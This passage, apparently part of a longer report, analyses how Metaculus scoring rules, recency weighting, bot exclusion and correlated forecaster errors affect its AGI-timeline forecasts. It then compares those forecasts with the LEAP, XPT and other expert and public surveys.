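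Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined what such rules encourage. One of them, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median on every question "with no thought". They also checked leading users' track records and found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community prediction, on both yes/no and numeric questions. The top-100 estimate is an expert's guess, but the top-ten case is direct evidence that a high rank did not require beating the community prediction.

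Users' accounts suggest the same. One user reported getting to about 70th place partly by matching the community and partly by making extreme forecasts on questions that were about to resolve. Another, who was 87th with 195 predictions, found that all but one of the top 20 had made more than 1,000. But the first user also knew most of the top 20 personally and was generally deeply impressed with them. A ranking that rewards volume can still have very good forecasters at the top if they are also the ones who enjoy forecasting enough to keep going.

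Metaculus had chosen to reward people for making many predictions. In 2021 the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected that its points system gave people little reason to put effort into any one question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes the dispute and the reply from Anthony Aguirre, the site's co-founder. He argued that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more predictions, and that careful forecasts still earned many more points than careless ones on the same question. Anyone who wanted to collect points without effort would do best by repeating the current median, which would not change it.

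That last argument holds only until there is news, because, as Sempere and Lawsen point out, people lazy enough to copy the median rarely return to update their forecasts, which then slow the community prediction's response. They also doubted that many people would find copying entertaining for long, since the points brought little except satisfaction. Some copying does seem to happen. A reader of *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* found that Metaculus users favor the exact median, even after allowing for their preference for multiples of five, but saw little evidence of herding overall.

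### Scores and medals since November 2023

In November 2023 Metaculus replaced points with two scores, Baseline and Peer. The Baseline score for a yes/no question is 100 × (log₂ p + 1), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. If 80% is the right probability, the average score is 28 per question.

The newcomer who copied 80% on 100 questions would therefore still expect about 2,800 points. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the site ranks users for Baseline medals by the sum of their scores, so users still gain by forecasting on more questions. Metaculus deliberately kept a score that people could "reliably increase with time, effort and skill", and designed it for users who like to forecast on everything.

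The Peer score was the larger change. It measures how much better a forecast did than the average of everyone else's, so the scores on any question add up to zero. Metaculus ranks people for Peer medals by their average score instead of their total. When it first tried this, the people at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then tried a minimum of 30 questions, and nearly all the winners had answered between 30 and 40.

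The final version added imaginary questions with a score of zero to short records until each person had 40. Since 2024, Metaculus has instead divided each person's total score by their coverage, which counts each question in proportion to how much of its lifetime the person had a forecast standing. Coverage below 30 is treated as 30. Someone who scores 20 on each of 20 questions, with a forecast standing throughout, therefore gets an average of 13.3 (400 divided by 30) instead of 20. Beyond about 30 questions, forecasting on more of them does not by itself raise the average.

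Averages, however, can give people a reason to avoid hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove this for the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster whose average is 0.16 should expect to worsen it on any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. At 40%, for example, the best possible expected score is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The Peer score reduces this problem by comparing people on the same question, but a strong forecaster may still skip a question on which everybody agrees, since there is little to gain.

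Tournaments, by contrast, moved toward rewarding people who answer more questions. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, since March 2024 the site has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero. It divides prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. If two forecasters both average 10 per question, but one answers 40 questions and the other 20, the first gets twice the score and four times the money. Tournaments that end after 1 June 2025 also pay no prizes below $50, which leaves even less for occasional participants. Unlike the old points, though, this system doesn't reward volume from people who do worse than their peers.

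Copying the community prediction still works to some extent. It beats most individual forecasters, so its Peer score is positive on average, and anyone who repeats it can expect a positive score too. Metaculus limits this on many tournament questions by hiding the community prediction at first, because forecasters who wait for it get no credit for the time before it appears.

People who can visit often have an advantage on all of these scores. Metaculus averages a user's score over the whole life of a question, so a sound forecast can end up scoring poorly if the user forgets to update it. Metaculus acknowledges that this makes it harder to tell whether a high score reflects good judgement or spare time, but accepts this because it wants forecasts to stay current.

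The question on the date of AGI can stay open until the end of 2199. When a question resolves early, Metaculus gives forecasters a score of zero for the remaining time. If AGI arrived in November 2030, the question would have run for about 10 of its 179 years, and forecasters would receive at most about 6% of the score they would otherwise have earned. People who forecast for rank or money have very little reason to keep that forecast up to date, so those who do update it are probably more interested in the subject than in the score.

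### Removing one user at a time

Core forecasters make far more forecasts than other people, but that doesn't tell us whether they improve the community prediction. Nikos Bosse, a researcher at Metaculus, tested this in *Analysing Individual Contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction* (2023). For each user, Bosse removed that user's forecasts from each yes/no question, recomputed the community prediction and compared its Brier score with the original. Bosse excluded questions with fewer than five forecasters and those on which the community was nearly certain.

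More than 90% of the contributions changed the Brier score by no more than 2%. One person's influence was usually smaller on questions with more forecasters, but even with more than 100, a single user could sometimes improve or worsen the score by 5–10%.

The average contribution improved the community prediction, but the average user made it slightly worse. This can happen because prolific users make many contributions but count only once in the average across users. Suppose one person improves the prediction by one unit on each of 100 questions, while nine others each answer one question and worsen the prediction by one unit. The average contribution is then helpful, even though nine of the ten people made predictions worse. Bosse concluded that the more prolific forecasters are important to the community prediction's accuracy. Among users who had forecast on at least 100 questions, the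 mean and median effects were both small improvements.

Users with better Brier scores tended to improve the community forecast more, but a surprising number with bad scores also improved it, and some with good scores made it worse. For example, if the community median is 97% and someone enters 90%, that person gets a good score if the event happens but has pulled the median the wrong way. Forecasts more confident than the median tended to improve it. Entering the exact median could change the community's score by more than 10%, for better or worse, probably because another forecast at the median makes it slower to move.

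Bosse, who disclosed being a Metaculus employee, described the work as exploratory and ran no statistical tests. The code is public. The finding about prolific users is plausible, but it may partly be due to people who forecast badly giving up before they reach 100 questions.

Removing people one at a time also can't show how much the core matters as a group. For example, if 30 of a question's 100 forecasters are core forecasters who all answer between 10% and 15%, and the other 70 are spread evenly from 20% to 80%, the median is about 37%. Removing any one core forecaster moves it by less than half a percentage point, but removing all 30 moves it to 50%. If core forecasters tend to agree with each other, they can largely determine the result together even when removing any one of them barely changes it. Nobody seems to have published a test that removes the whole core from Metaculus's AI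 questions.

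## How forecasts are combined and how independent they are

Metaculus counts only one forecast per person on each question. But the community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, so on a popular question some forecasts count much more than others.

### The weighting formula

Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each user and numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1. Forecast number k gets a weight proportional to e^√k, where e is about 2.718. The community prediction on a yes/no question is the weighted median, the value with half the total weight on each side. On a date question, Metaculus uses the same weights to combine the users' probability curves into one, and the published median is the date with half the combined probability on each side.

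With 1,000 forecasts, the newest forecast has about five times the weight of the 900th and about 10,000 times the weight of the 500th. The newest 100 carry about 81% of the total weight, and the newest 200 carry about 97%. Metaculus wants the prediction to respond to big changes in opinion without being very sensitive to outliers. Its rule of thumb is that about √n people have to forecast or update before a prediction with n forecasters changes substantially. For the AGI date question, which has about 1,900 forecasters, that would be about 44 people.

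If all 1,900 forecasters still have a forecast standing, the newest 60 or so forecasts carry half of the weight and the newest 200 carry 91%. The oldest 1,000 carry about 0.0005%. The forecaster count on the question page therefore greatly overstates how many people determine the median at any moment.

The weights also affect who those people are likely to be. The question had 1,499 forecasters in early 2025. Those who haven't updated since then rank 1,499th at best, counting from the oldest forecast to the newest, and together have less than 1% of the weight. People who have joined or updated since have the rest. The 400 or so newcomers are about a fifth of the forecasters, but they could have nearly all of the weight if few earlier forecasters came back, or very little if a few hundred earlier forecasters update every month. Metaculus doesn't publish how the weight is split between newcomers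 and earlier forecasters.

Metaculus users can keep the weight of an old forecast by "reaffirming" it, which means entering the same value again so that it counts as one of the newest. If 100 people expect AGI around 2030 and reaffirm every week, while 900 people expected it around 2050 and forecast once, years ago, the published median would be close to 2030.

An old forecast is usually worth less than a new one, because the forecaster hadn't seen later developments. Someone who last thought about AGI in 2021, for example, had seen none of the progress since. Giving recent forecasts more weight therefore probably makes the community prediction more accurate. It also makes the prediction less representative of everyone who has taken part, because it favours people who follow the subject closely enough to return.

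### Withdrawn and expired forecasts

Users can withdraw a forecast while a question is open, after which it no longer counts. In Metaculus's example, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. Bailey then withdraws and the prediction drops to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts, even though nobody has changed their mind. The withdrawal isn't retroactive, so the graph still shows 60% for the earlier days.

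Metaculus automatically withdraws forecasts to limit the effect of stale ones. By default, a forecast expires after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user updates or reaffirms it. The site emails a reminder first, and users can change the percentage in their settings.

By default, a forecast on a three-month question expires after about nine days. The AGI date question lasts about 179 years, so a forecast on it expires after almost 18 years, and one made in August 2020 could count until 2038. On that question, nearly all of the reduction in old forecasts' influence comes from the recency weights.

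### Bots

Metaculus excludes bots from the combined forecast by default, on AI questions as on any others. Unless a label in the sidebar indicates that bots are included, the forecast shown on an AI question comes only from accounts that Metaculus treats as human.

This exclusion mattered less when bots were poor forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI had won it (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). Bots had been near the top for weeks. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, shows the leaderboard on 20 August, with one bot in first place and two others in fourth and fifth. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

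Adding every bot to the community prediction would still be a mistake, because adding weaker forecasters can make a combined forecast worse. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared teams of bots with a team of ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters. The ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the humans, a statistical tie, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

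The recency weights would make this worse. If 274 bots updated every day on a question with 1,000 human forecasters, most of whom rarely returned, the bots would carry about 98% of the weight in the community prediction. The exclusion prevents this, but it applies only to bot accounts, so a person can still ask a chatbot for a probability and enter it as their own.

### The Metaculus prediction

The older Metaculus prediction gave more weight to people with good records. According to *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, it also pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%.

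Pushing a combined forecast towards the extremes makes sense if the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start from 50%, each finds a separate piece of evidence, and each ends up at 70%. Someone with both pieces should be at about 84%, because the two odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9. But if they both read the same article, 70% is already right, and raising it would make the forecast overconfident. How far to push the forecast therefore depends on how independent the forecasters are.

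Unlike the community median, the Metaculus prediction was hard to copy. Lehmann notes that Metaculus usually hid it until forecasting on a question closed.

Its advantage was small on most subjects. For questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. *metaculus predictions are much better than low information* gives scores of 0.122 and 0.127 across all yes/no questions, but the gap was much larger on AI questions, at 0.160 and 0.210. This could mean that a good record was especially informative about AI, or it could be chance, since there were fewer AI questions and a handful of surprises could account for much of the difference.

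Since November 2024, Metaculus has shown the Metaculus prediction only in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer. The main number on an AI question is therefore not adjusted for forecasters' skill.

### What shared errors do to a large crowd

Forecasts are independent, in the sense that matters here, when one person's error is no guide to anyone else's. Suppose n people make forecasts with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. If the variance of one person's error is σ², the variance of the error in their average is

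σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent forecasts, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. Correlated forecasts are therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent ones, and that effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

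If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.2, a crowd of 1,000 is equivalent to about five independent forecasters. A crowd of a million would also be equivalent to about five, because the effective number of forecasters cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

If 1,900 people are each typically off by ten years, their average would be off by about four and a half years with that correlation, compared with three months if their errors were independent.

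The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier research in which the errors of people in a crowd typically had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At those correlations, 1,000 people would be worth between three and ten independent forecasters. Nobody can measure the correlation for long-range AI forecasts on Metaculus until enough of those questions have resolved.

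The formula also assumes a plain average, while Metaculus uses recency weights and, on yes/no questions, a median. Unequal weights reduce the effective number of forecasts even when errors are independent. In an average with Metaculus's weights, 1,900 independent forecasts would be equivalent to about 170 equally weighted ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the weights hardly matter, because 170 and 1,900 forecasts are each equivalent to about five independent ones. A median protects against a few wild answers but not against an error that most people share.

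### Do more forecasters make better forecasts?

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, tested this on 626 Metaculus yes/no questions with horizons under a year. Dillon took the community median from the first quarter of each question's lifetime, before late news could settle the answer, and compared its Brier score with the number of forecasters at that point.

Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score about 0.012 lower. At that rate, going from 8 forecasters to 128 would lower the score by 0.048, about the difference between well-calibrated forecasts of 73% and 82%. But the 95% confidence interval for each doubling ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002, so the data are consistent with no effect.

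Popular questions may be easier, so Dillon also followed individual questions as they gained forecasters. On 163 questions that ended up with between 32 and 90 forecasters, the average Brier score fell from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Some of that improvement must have come from news that arrived in the meantime. Dillon concluded that accuracy improves slowly after about ten forecasters, and that a prediction from ten people deserves almost as much confidence as one from 30.

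We would expect this pattern if errors were correlated, but independent errors could also produce it. With a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited crowd is equivalent to only five independent forecasts, and the first ten people are already equivalent to 3.6. If errors are independent, ten forecasts already cancel most of the individual mistakes, and the remaining error comes mainly from the unpredictability of the events themselves. Dillon's results are therefore a reason not to be impressed by a large number of forecasters, but they don't show how correlated the errors are.

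### Seeing the median

Metaculus hides the community prediction for an initial period, after which users can see it before they answer. Lehmann describes an interface that shows forecasters the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the forecasts. Users can hide the community prediction in their settings, but otherwise anyone who recently joined the AGI date question could have looked at the median before forecasting.

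Partial copying is probably more common than the outright copying that Sempere and Lawsen described, and harder to detect. Someone who privately expects AGI in 2045 might see a median of 2031 and enter 2038. This is reasonable for one person, since the median is usually more accurate than an individual's guess. But if everyone moves halfway towards the median, the spread of forecasts halves even though nobody has learned anything about AI and the median is no more accurate. Readers could then take the narrower spread as a sign that the forecasters had good reasons to agree.

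Dillon looked for this kind of herding. If later forecasters mostly followed the median, the middle half of the forecasts should have become narrower as more people joined. On average it was 22 percentage points wide with 4 forecasters and 21 with 8, 16 and 32. The median also kept moving, by about 7 points between 8 and 16 forecasters and about 7 more between 16 and 32. Later forecasters were evidently contributing their own opinions or news.

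That is fairly good evidence against heavy copying on short questions. It doesn't rule out a steady share of copiers, because Dillon tested whether herding grew as more people joined. The figures cover only the first 32 forecasters on questions with horizons under a year. On longer-range questions, forecasters have much less evidence of their own and so more reason to defer to the crowd.

### The same reading and the same assumptions

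People can make the same mistakes without seeing each other's forecasts. If many of them found Metaculus through the same blogs and forums, they may have read the same arguments about AI before they forecast. Suppose a widely read essay overestimates how quickly AI will improve, and half of the forecasters make their predicted dates three years earlier after reading it. They would all be honestly reporting their own opinions, and Dillon's check for herding would show nothing unusual.

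Shared assumptions can have the same effect. Forecasters on the AGI date question have to guess how strictly Metaculus will apply the robotics requirement. If nearly all of them expect a lenient reading and the administrators turn out to be strict, nearly all of their forecasts will be too early. Forecasters who assume that spending on computer chips will keep growing will also make similar errors if the spending stops.

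Shared reading can also improve every forecaster's accuracy, and only comparing their forecasts with outcomes over many questions would show whether it has made them more or less accurate.

### A shared incentive

Metaculus's scoring may also push many forecasters in the same direction. One question asked whether Ukraine would sever the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. It could resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end of 2023, so forecasters who leaned towards "yes" might collect points quickly, while those who leaned towards "no" had to wait.

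Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that a forecaster who prefers early rewards does best by overstating the chance of such an event. Suppose the event can happen early or late, and the forecaster believes that it has a total probability p and a probability q of happening early. If an early reward is worth 1 + d times as much as a late one, the forecast with the best expected reward is

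(p + qd) / (1 + qd)

For example, suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance of happening, including a 30% chance of happening early, and values early rewards 10% more than later ones. Entering about 51.5% would maximise their expected reward. Hoga and Lehmann prove that, on questions about when something will happen, the same impatience gives forecasters an incentive to predict dates that are too early.

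They then looked for the effect in Metaculus data up to August 2024. They sorted 2,005 yes/no questions by hand and compared 775 that resolved on a fixed date with 798 on which the event could happen early. For 202 people who had forecast on at least 40 questions of each kind, they compared each person's forecasts on the two kinds, so differences between the people who chose each kind could not explain the result. They also adjusted for differences in topic.

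The forecasts on fixed-date questions were very well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as forecasters expected. On the other questions the forecasts were too high, averaging 79% for events that happened 70% of the time. Moderate overestimation was common among the 202 forecasters and was not strongly related to how many forecasts a person had made, so a crowd of highly active users would share the error.

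Impatience probably isn't the whole explanation. By Hoga and Lehmann's formula, a forecaster who believes 70% should enter 79% only if an early reward is worth at least 60% more than a late one. Half of the forecasts in their data were for no more than 118 days ahead, and few people are that impatient over a few months. Many forecasters may also overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they can't separate preferences from a closely related bias. They favour impatience as the explanation because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, which rules out a habit of saying "yes". But people who overestimate the chance of an event also underestimate the chance that it doesn't happen, so that bias would produce the same low forecasts.

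It isn't clear how far the error affects AI dates. AI questions received only 3% of the forecasts on events that could happen early, and most long-range questions had not resolved in time for the study. Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to be larger over long periods. Someone who forecasts AGI for the 22nd century is unlikely to live long enough to receive the points, which would favour earlier dates. But the AGI date question offers so few points that many people may ignore them and say what they think.

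### The same AI models

Forecasters who consult AI models may take on the models' mistakes. Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from three different companies, and calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from the forecast. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

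The models had probably seen some of the answers in training, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 27% of questions where this seemed likely. By the formula for the effective number, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro puts the figure at 1.3. A forecaster therefore learns little more from all three agreeing than from asking one.

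The figure of 0.77 overstates how similar the models' mistakes are. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.7, although neither made a mistake. Chance outcomes like this raise the correlation between any two forecasters' errors on yes/no questions. Spiro compares the models with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but human forecasters would probably also have exceeded that range on these same questions.

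Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to the Metaculus crowd, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Spiro compared each question's last community prediction before November 2022 with its first after January 2023. The forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But they also moved towards the true outcomes, as forecasts usually do when news arrives, and the models' answers were often closer to the truth too.

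After Spiro allowed for the movement towards the truth, the crowd moved an estimated 2% of the way from its old forecast to the models' answer (0.023, 95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that none existed. Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions.

Spiro also compared the biases of the crowd and the models across five subjects. Before ChatGPT, the biases were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. Among questions that resolved afterwards, the correlation fell to −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people had begun to copy the models. On technology questions, the crowd's forecasts went from 25 percentage points too high on average to 8 points too low.

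The technology figures come from only 16 questions before ChatGPT and eight after it, and chance could easily have produced the overall change. But forecasters' biases were already similar to the models' before ChatGPT, so people could not have picked them up from it. Spiro thinks the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion may get the same mistake that other forecasters have already made.

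The comparison of forecasts before and after ChatGPT's release also ended very early. Many of the later forecasts came from February 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for forecasting and the models were much worse at it than the Metaculus crowd, so forecasters had little reason to copy them. By late 2026 the best AI systems were winning forecasting contests, and consulting one had become a sensible way to improve a forecast. If many people do so on the AGI date question, their individual forecasts could become more accurate but less independent of each other. Metaculus's exclusion of bot accounts would not prevent this.

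## How the AI forecasts differ from those of experts, superforecasters and the public

Going by the headline dates, Metaculus forecasters expect AGI 16 to 19 years sooner than the superforecasters and experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel every month. The first waves included 68 economists (most of them professors), 119 people who work on AI policy and 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public also took part. Most had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weighted their answers to match the US population.

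The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The table compares the answers reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* with the Metaculus median.

| Group and date | Who answered | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | About 1,900 volunteers who chose the question | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers questions in many fields, writes programs and shows robotic skill | Median of November 2030 |
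| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders | Most LEAP panellists agree that AI outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median of 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | People with high accuracy in earlier tournaments | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median of 2047 |

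Timing explains very little of this gap. A newsletter, *AGI Timelines* (2026), put the Metaculus median at 2031 in February 2026, so the median was probably close to 2031 during the LEAP survey too.

The two groups differ even more on the later dates. LEAP experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming that it arrives this century. Metaculus forecasters give it a 75% chance by October 2036, which is earlier than the experts' 25% date.

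The headline dates also understate the gap, because the LEAP dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall chance of arrival reaches 50% when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5%. A straight line between the experts' 50% date (2050) and their 75% date (2065) reaches 62.5% in about 2057, 27 years after the Metaculus median. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

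### What the groups were asked

It isn't obvious which definition of AGI is harder to meet. Metaculus requires robotic skill, which LEAP leaves out. But 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that a system could meet the Metaculus criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs. It notes that the Metaculus definition includes nothing about carrying out long projects or having new scientific ideas. LEAP's definition includes both because it covers every desk occupation.

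The LEAP question is also about when most of the panel will vote that AGI exists, which could be some time after the first such system appears. A footnote to the results describes AGI differently again, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

Similar wording in an earlier LEAP question also caused confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report presented one result as the probability that experts gave to "rapid" AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explains that panellists had instead estimated what percentage of the 2030 panel would choose "rapid". Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The most likely percentage is then 5%, although the panellist's probability of rapid progress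 is 30%. The institute corrected the report and, according to comments on its post *Introducing LEAP*, corrected that post as well.

AI researchers' answers depend just as much on the wording, as the 69-year gap in the survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues showed. The earlier of the two dates was for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. 80,000 Hours reports another inconsistency in the researchers' answers. Their median estimate was only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, although HLMI would have to be able to do that job too. Sarma and colleagues add that framing the same definition differently can move estimates by 10 to 15 years.

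Differences of that size could explain much of the gap between Metaculus and LEAP. But the real gap could also be larger than it looks, since nobody knows when LEAP's experts would expect a system to meet the Metaculus criteria.

### The 2022 tournament and ChatGPT

The most quoted evidence that superforecasters disagree with Metaculus comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or general existential risk. They wrote down the reasons for their forecasts, worked in teams and tried to persuade each other, and the institute offered rewards for accuracy and good arguments.

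80,000 Hours compares AGI forecasts by 33 of the tournament's superforecasters with those on Metaculus. The superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 (a table in the same article lists 2047), while Metaculus forecasters, as of December 2024, gave a 25% chance by 2027. 80,000 Hours says both groups used the same definition of AGI.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and the main Metaculus question defined the AI being forecast differently. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists four requirements in the tournament's definition: passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answering questions well across many fields, solving interview-level programming problems, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The main Metaculus question requires robotic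 skill instead of the game. Hadshar judges the tournament's definition to be easier to meet than that of the main Metaculus question but harder than that of the "weakly general" one.

The 25% date also appears to be an estimate. Hadshar describes forecasts of the 5%, 50% and 95% dates, for which the superforecasters' medians were 2035, 2060 and 2120. A straight line between the first two reaches 25% in about 2046.

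The comparison also mixes forecasts from different years. The tournament's participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Metaculus forecasters had two more years to react. Hadshar gives the Metaculus medians for the day the tournament's forecasts ended, so the two groups can be compared as of the same date.

| Date | Group | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
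| October 2022 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| October 2022 | Metaculus | General AI, with robotics | 2040 |
| October 2022 | XPT superforecasters (32–34 people) | The tournament's four requirements | 2060 |
| October 2022 | XPT experts on AI (9 people) | The tournament's four requirements | 2046 |
| October 2023 | AI authors (2,778 people) | HLMI | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Metaculus (over 1,000 people) | General AI, with robotics | 2031 |

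The superforecasters' median was 29 years later than the Metaculus median of December 2024, but only 20 years later than the Metaculus median on the same day in October 2022. The two-year difference in timing therefore accounts for nine of the 29 years. Correcting for the difference in definitions widens the gap. If the tournament's requirements were between Metaculus's two definitions in difficulty, Metaculus forecasters would probably have given a date between 2028 and 2040 in October 2022, which is 20 to 32 years earlier than the superforecasters' median.

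ChatGPT and the models that followed it also changed other people's forecasts. AI Impacts reports that AI researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only about a year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came forward by 13 years in the survey 14 months later. That survey covered six publication venues instead of two, so the change may partly reflect a different mix of respondents.

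Superforecasters seem to have moved by a similar amount, from 2060 in the tournament to 2047 in LEAP, although the panels and definitions differed. The Metaculus median moved about nine years earlier over the same period. The gap remained in 2026, but it should have nearly closed by then if the superforecasters of 2022 had given later dates only because they hadn't seen ChatGPT.

Hadshar also describes a follow-up survey of the tournament's participants that ran from November 2022 to February 2023, partly after ChatGPT's release. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The survey used a much stronger definition of AGI, in which cheap AI could fully replace human labour or transform the economy to a comparable extent, so this doesn't mean that ChatGPT made them more sceptical. This time, participants had no incentive for accuracy and no teams to discuss the question with.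 Their answers weren't very consistent. About 26% of superforecasters considered AGI at least 50% likely by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%.

Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments for later dates includes the claim that Metaculus is biased towards optimism on AI, so at least some participants knew of its forecasts and chose to discount them. The superforecasters also influenced one another. The spread of their median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%, though there were only nine experts.

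### The same question, different people

Forecasts depend on who makes them, and the clearest evidence comes from groups that were asked the same questions at the same time. In the 2022 tournament, the median date was 2046 among AI experts and 2060 among superforecasters. The experts' median was much closer to the Metaculus median of 2040.

By spring 2026 the order had reversed, and LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI to arrive three years earlier than its experts did. LEAP's "experts" include many economists and policy researchers, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that skilled forecasters aren't always more sceptical about AI than specialists are. Superforecasters also raised their expectations faster. Panellists rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the mean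 forecast rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and by 0.20 among experts who had answered both times. The public's mean rose by only 0.07, to 7.25.

LEAP's three groups can agree about the near future but disagree about later years. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI models complete with 80% success, based on how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave began. For the end of 2026, the median forecast of the record was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. But the groups' median dates for reaching eight hours were up to nine years apart, with superforecasters expecting it earliest and the public latest.

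The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. They expected the record to grow by a factor of about 2.3 in eight months, then take until 2030 to grow by nearly the same factor again. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the second question without checking it against the first. Either way, an expert panel that gives a late date hasn't necessarily thought more carefully than Metaculus forecasters who give an early one. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model with a record of three hours and six minutes, so the last people to answer could have known that most of the growth expected by December had already happened.

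The results don't include an AGI date for the public. The public seems less enthusiastic about AI, with 42% expecting it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. This and the date for eight-hour tasks suggest that the public's median date for AGI would be later than the Metaculus median, but not by how much.

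Another comparison uses a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would develop over the year. The organisers recruited them mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter, according to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results with them. Of the respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it. The respondents included Peter Wildeford, one of the top-ranked forecasters on Metaculus.

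Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The AI authors, who were given essentially the same definition in October 2023, had a median of 2047, 17 years later. The AI Digest's respondents had about 15 more months of news. If the authors' median had moved 13 years earlier in that time, as it had between their previous two surveys, it would have been 2034, still four years later than the AI Digest's. It probably hadn't moved that far, because AI researchers in the December 2024 survey that Todd describes still put a Millennium-level mathematical result at about 2054. Anyone who expected machines to do every task by 2034 should have given a much earlier date. Most of the 17-year difference seems to come from who answered.

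The AI Digest median of 2030 is close to Metaculus's December 2024 median of 2031. Metaculus used a different definition, so the match could be partly accidental. Still, the median from a crowd recruited from readers of AI newsletters was closer to the Metaculus median than the one from a much larger survey of people who publish AI research.

### How beliefs about AGI affect other forecasts

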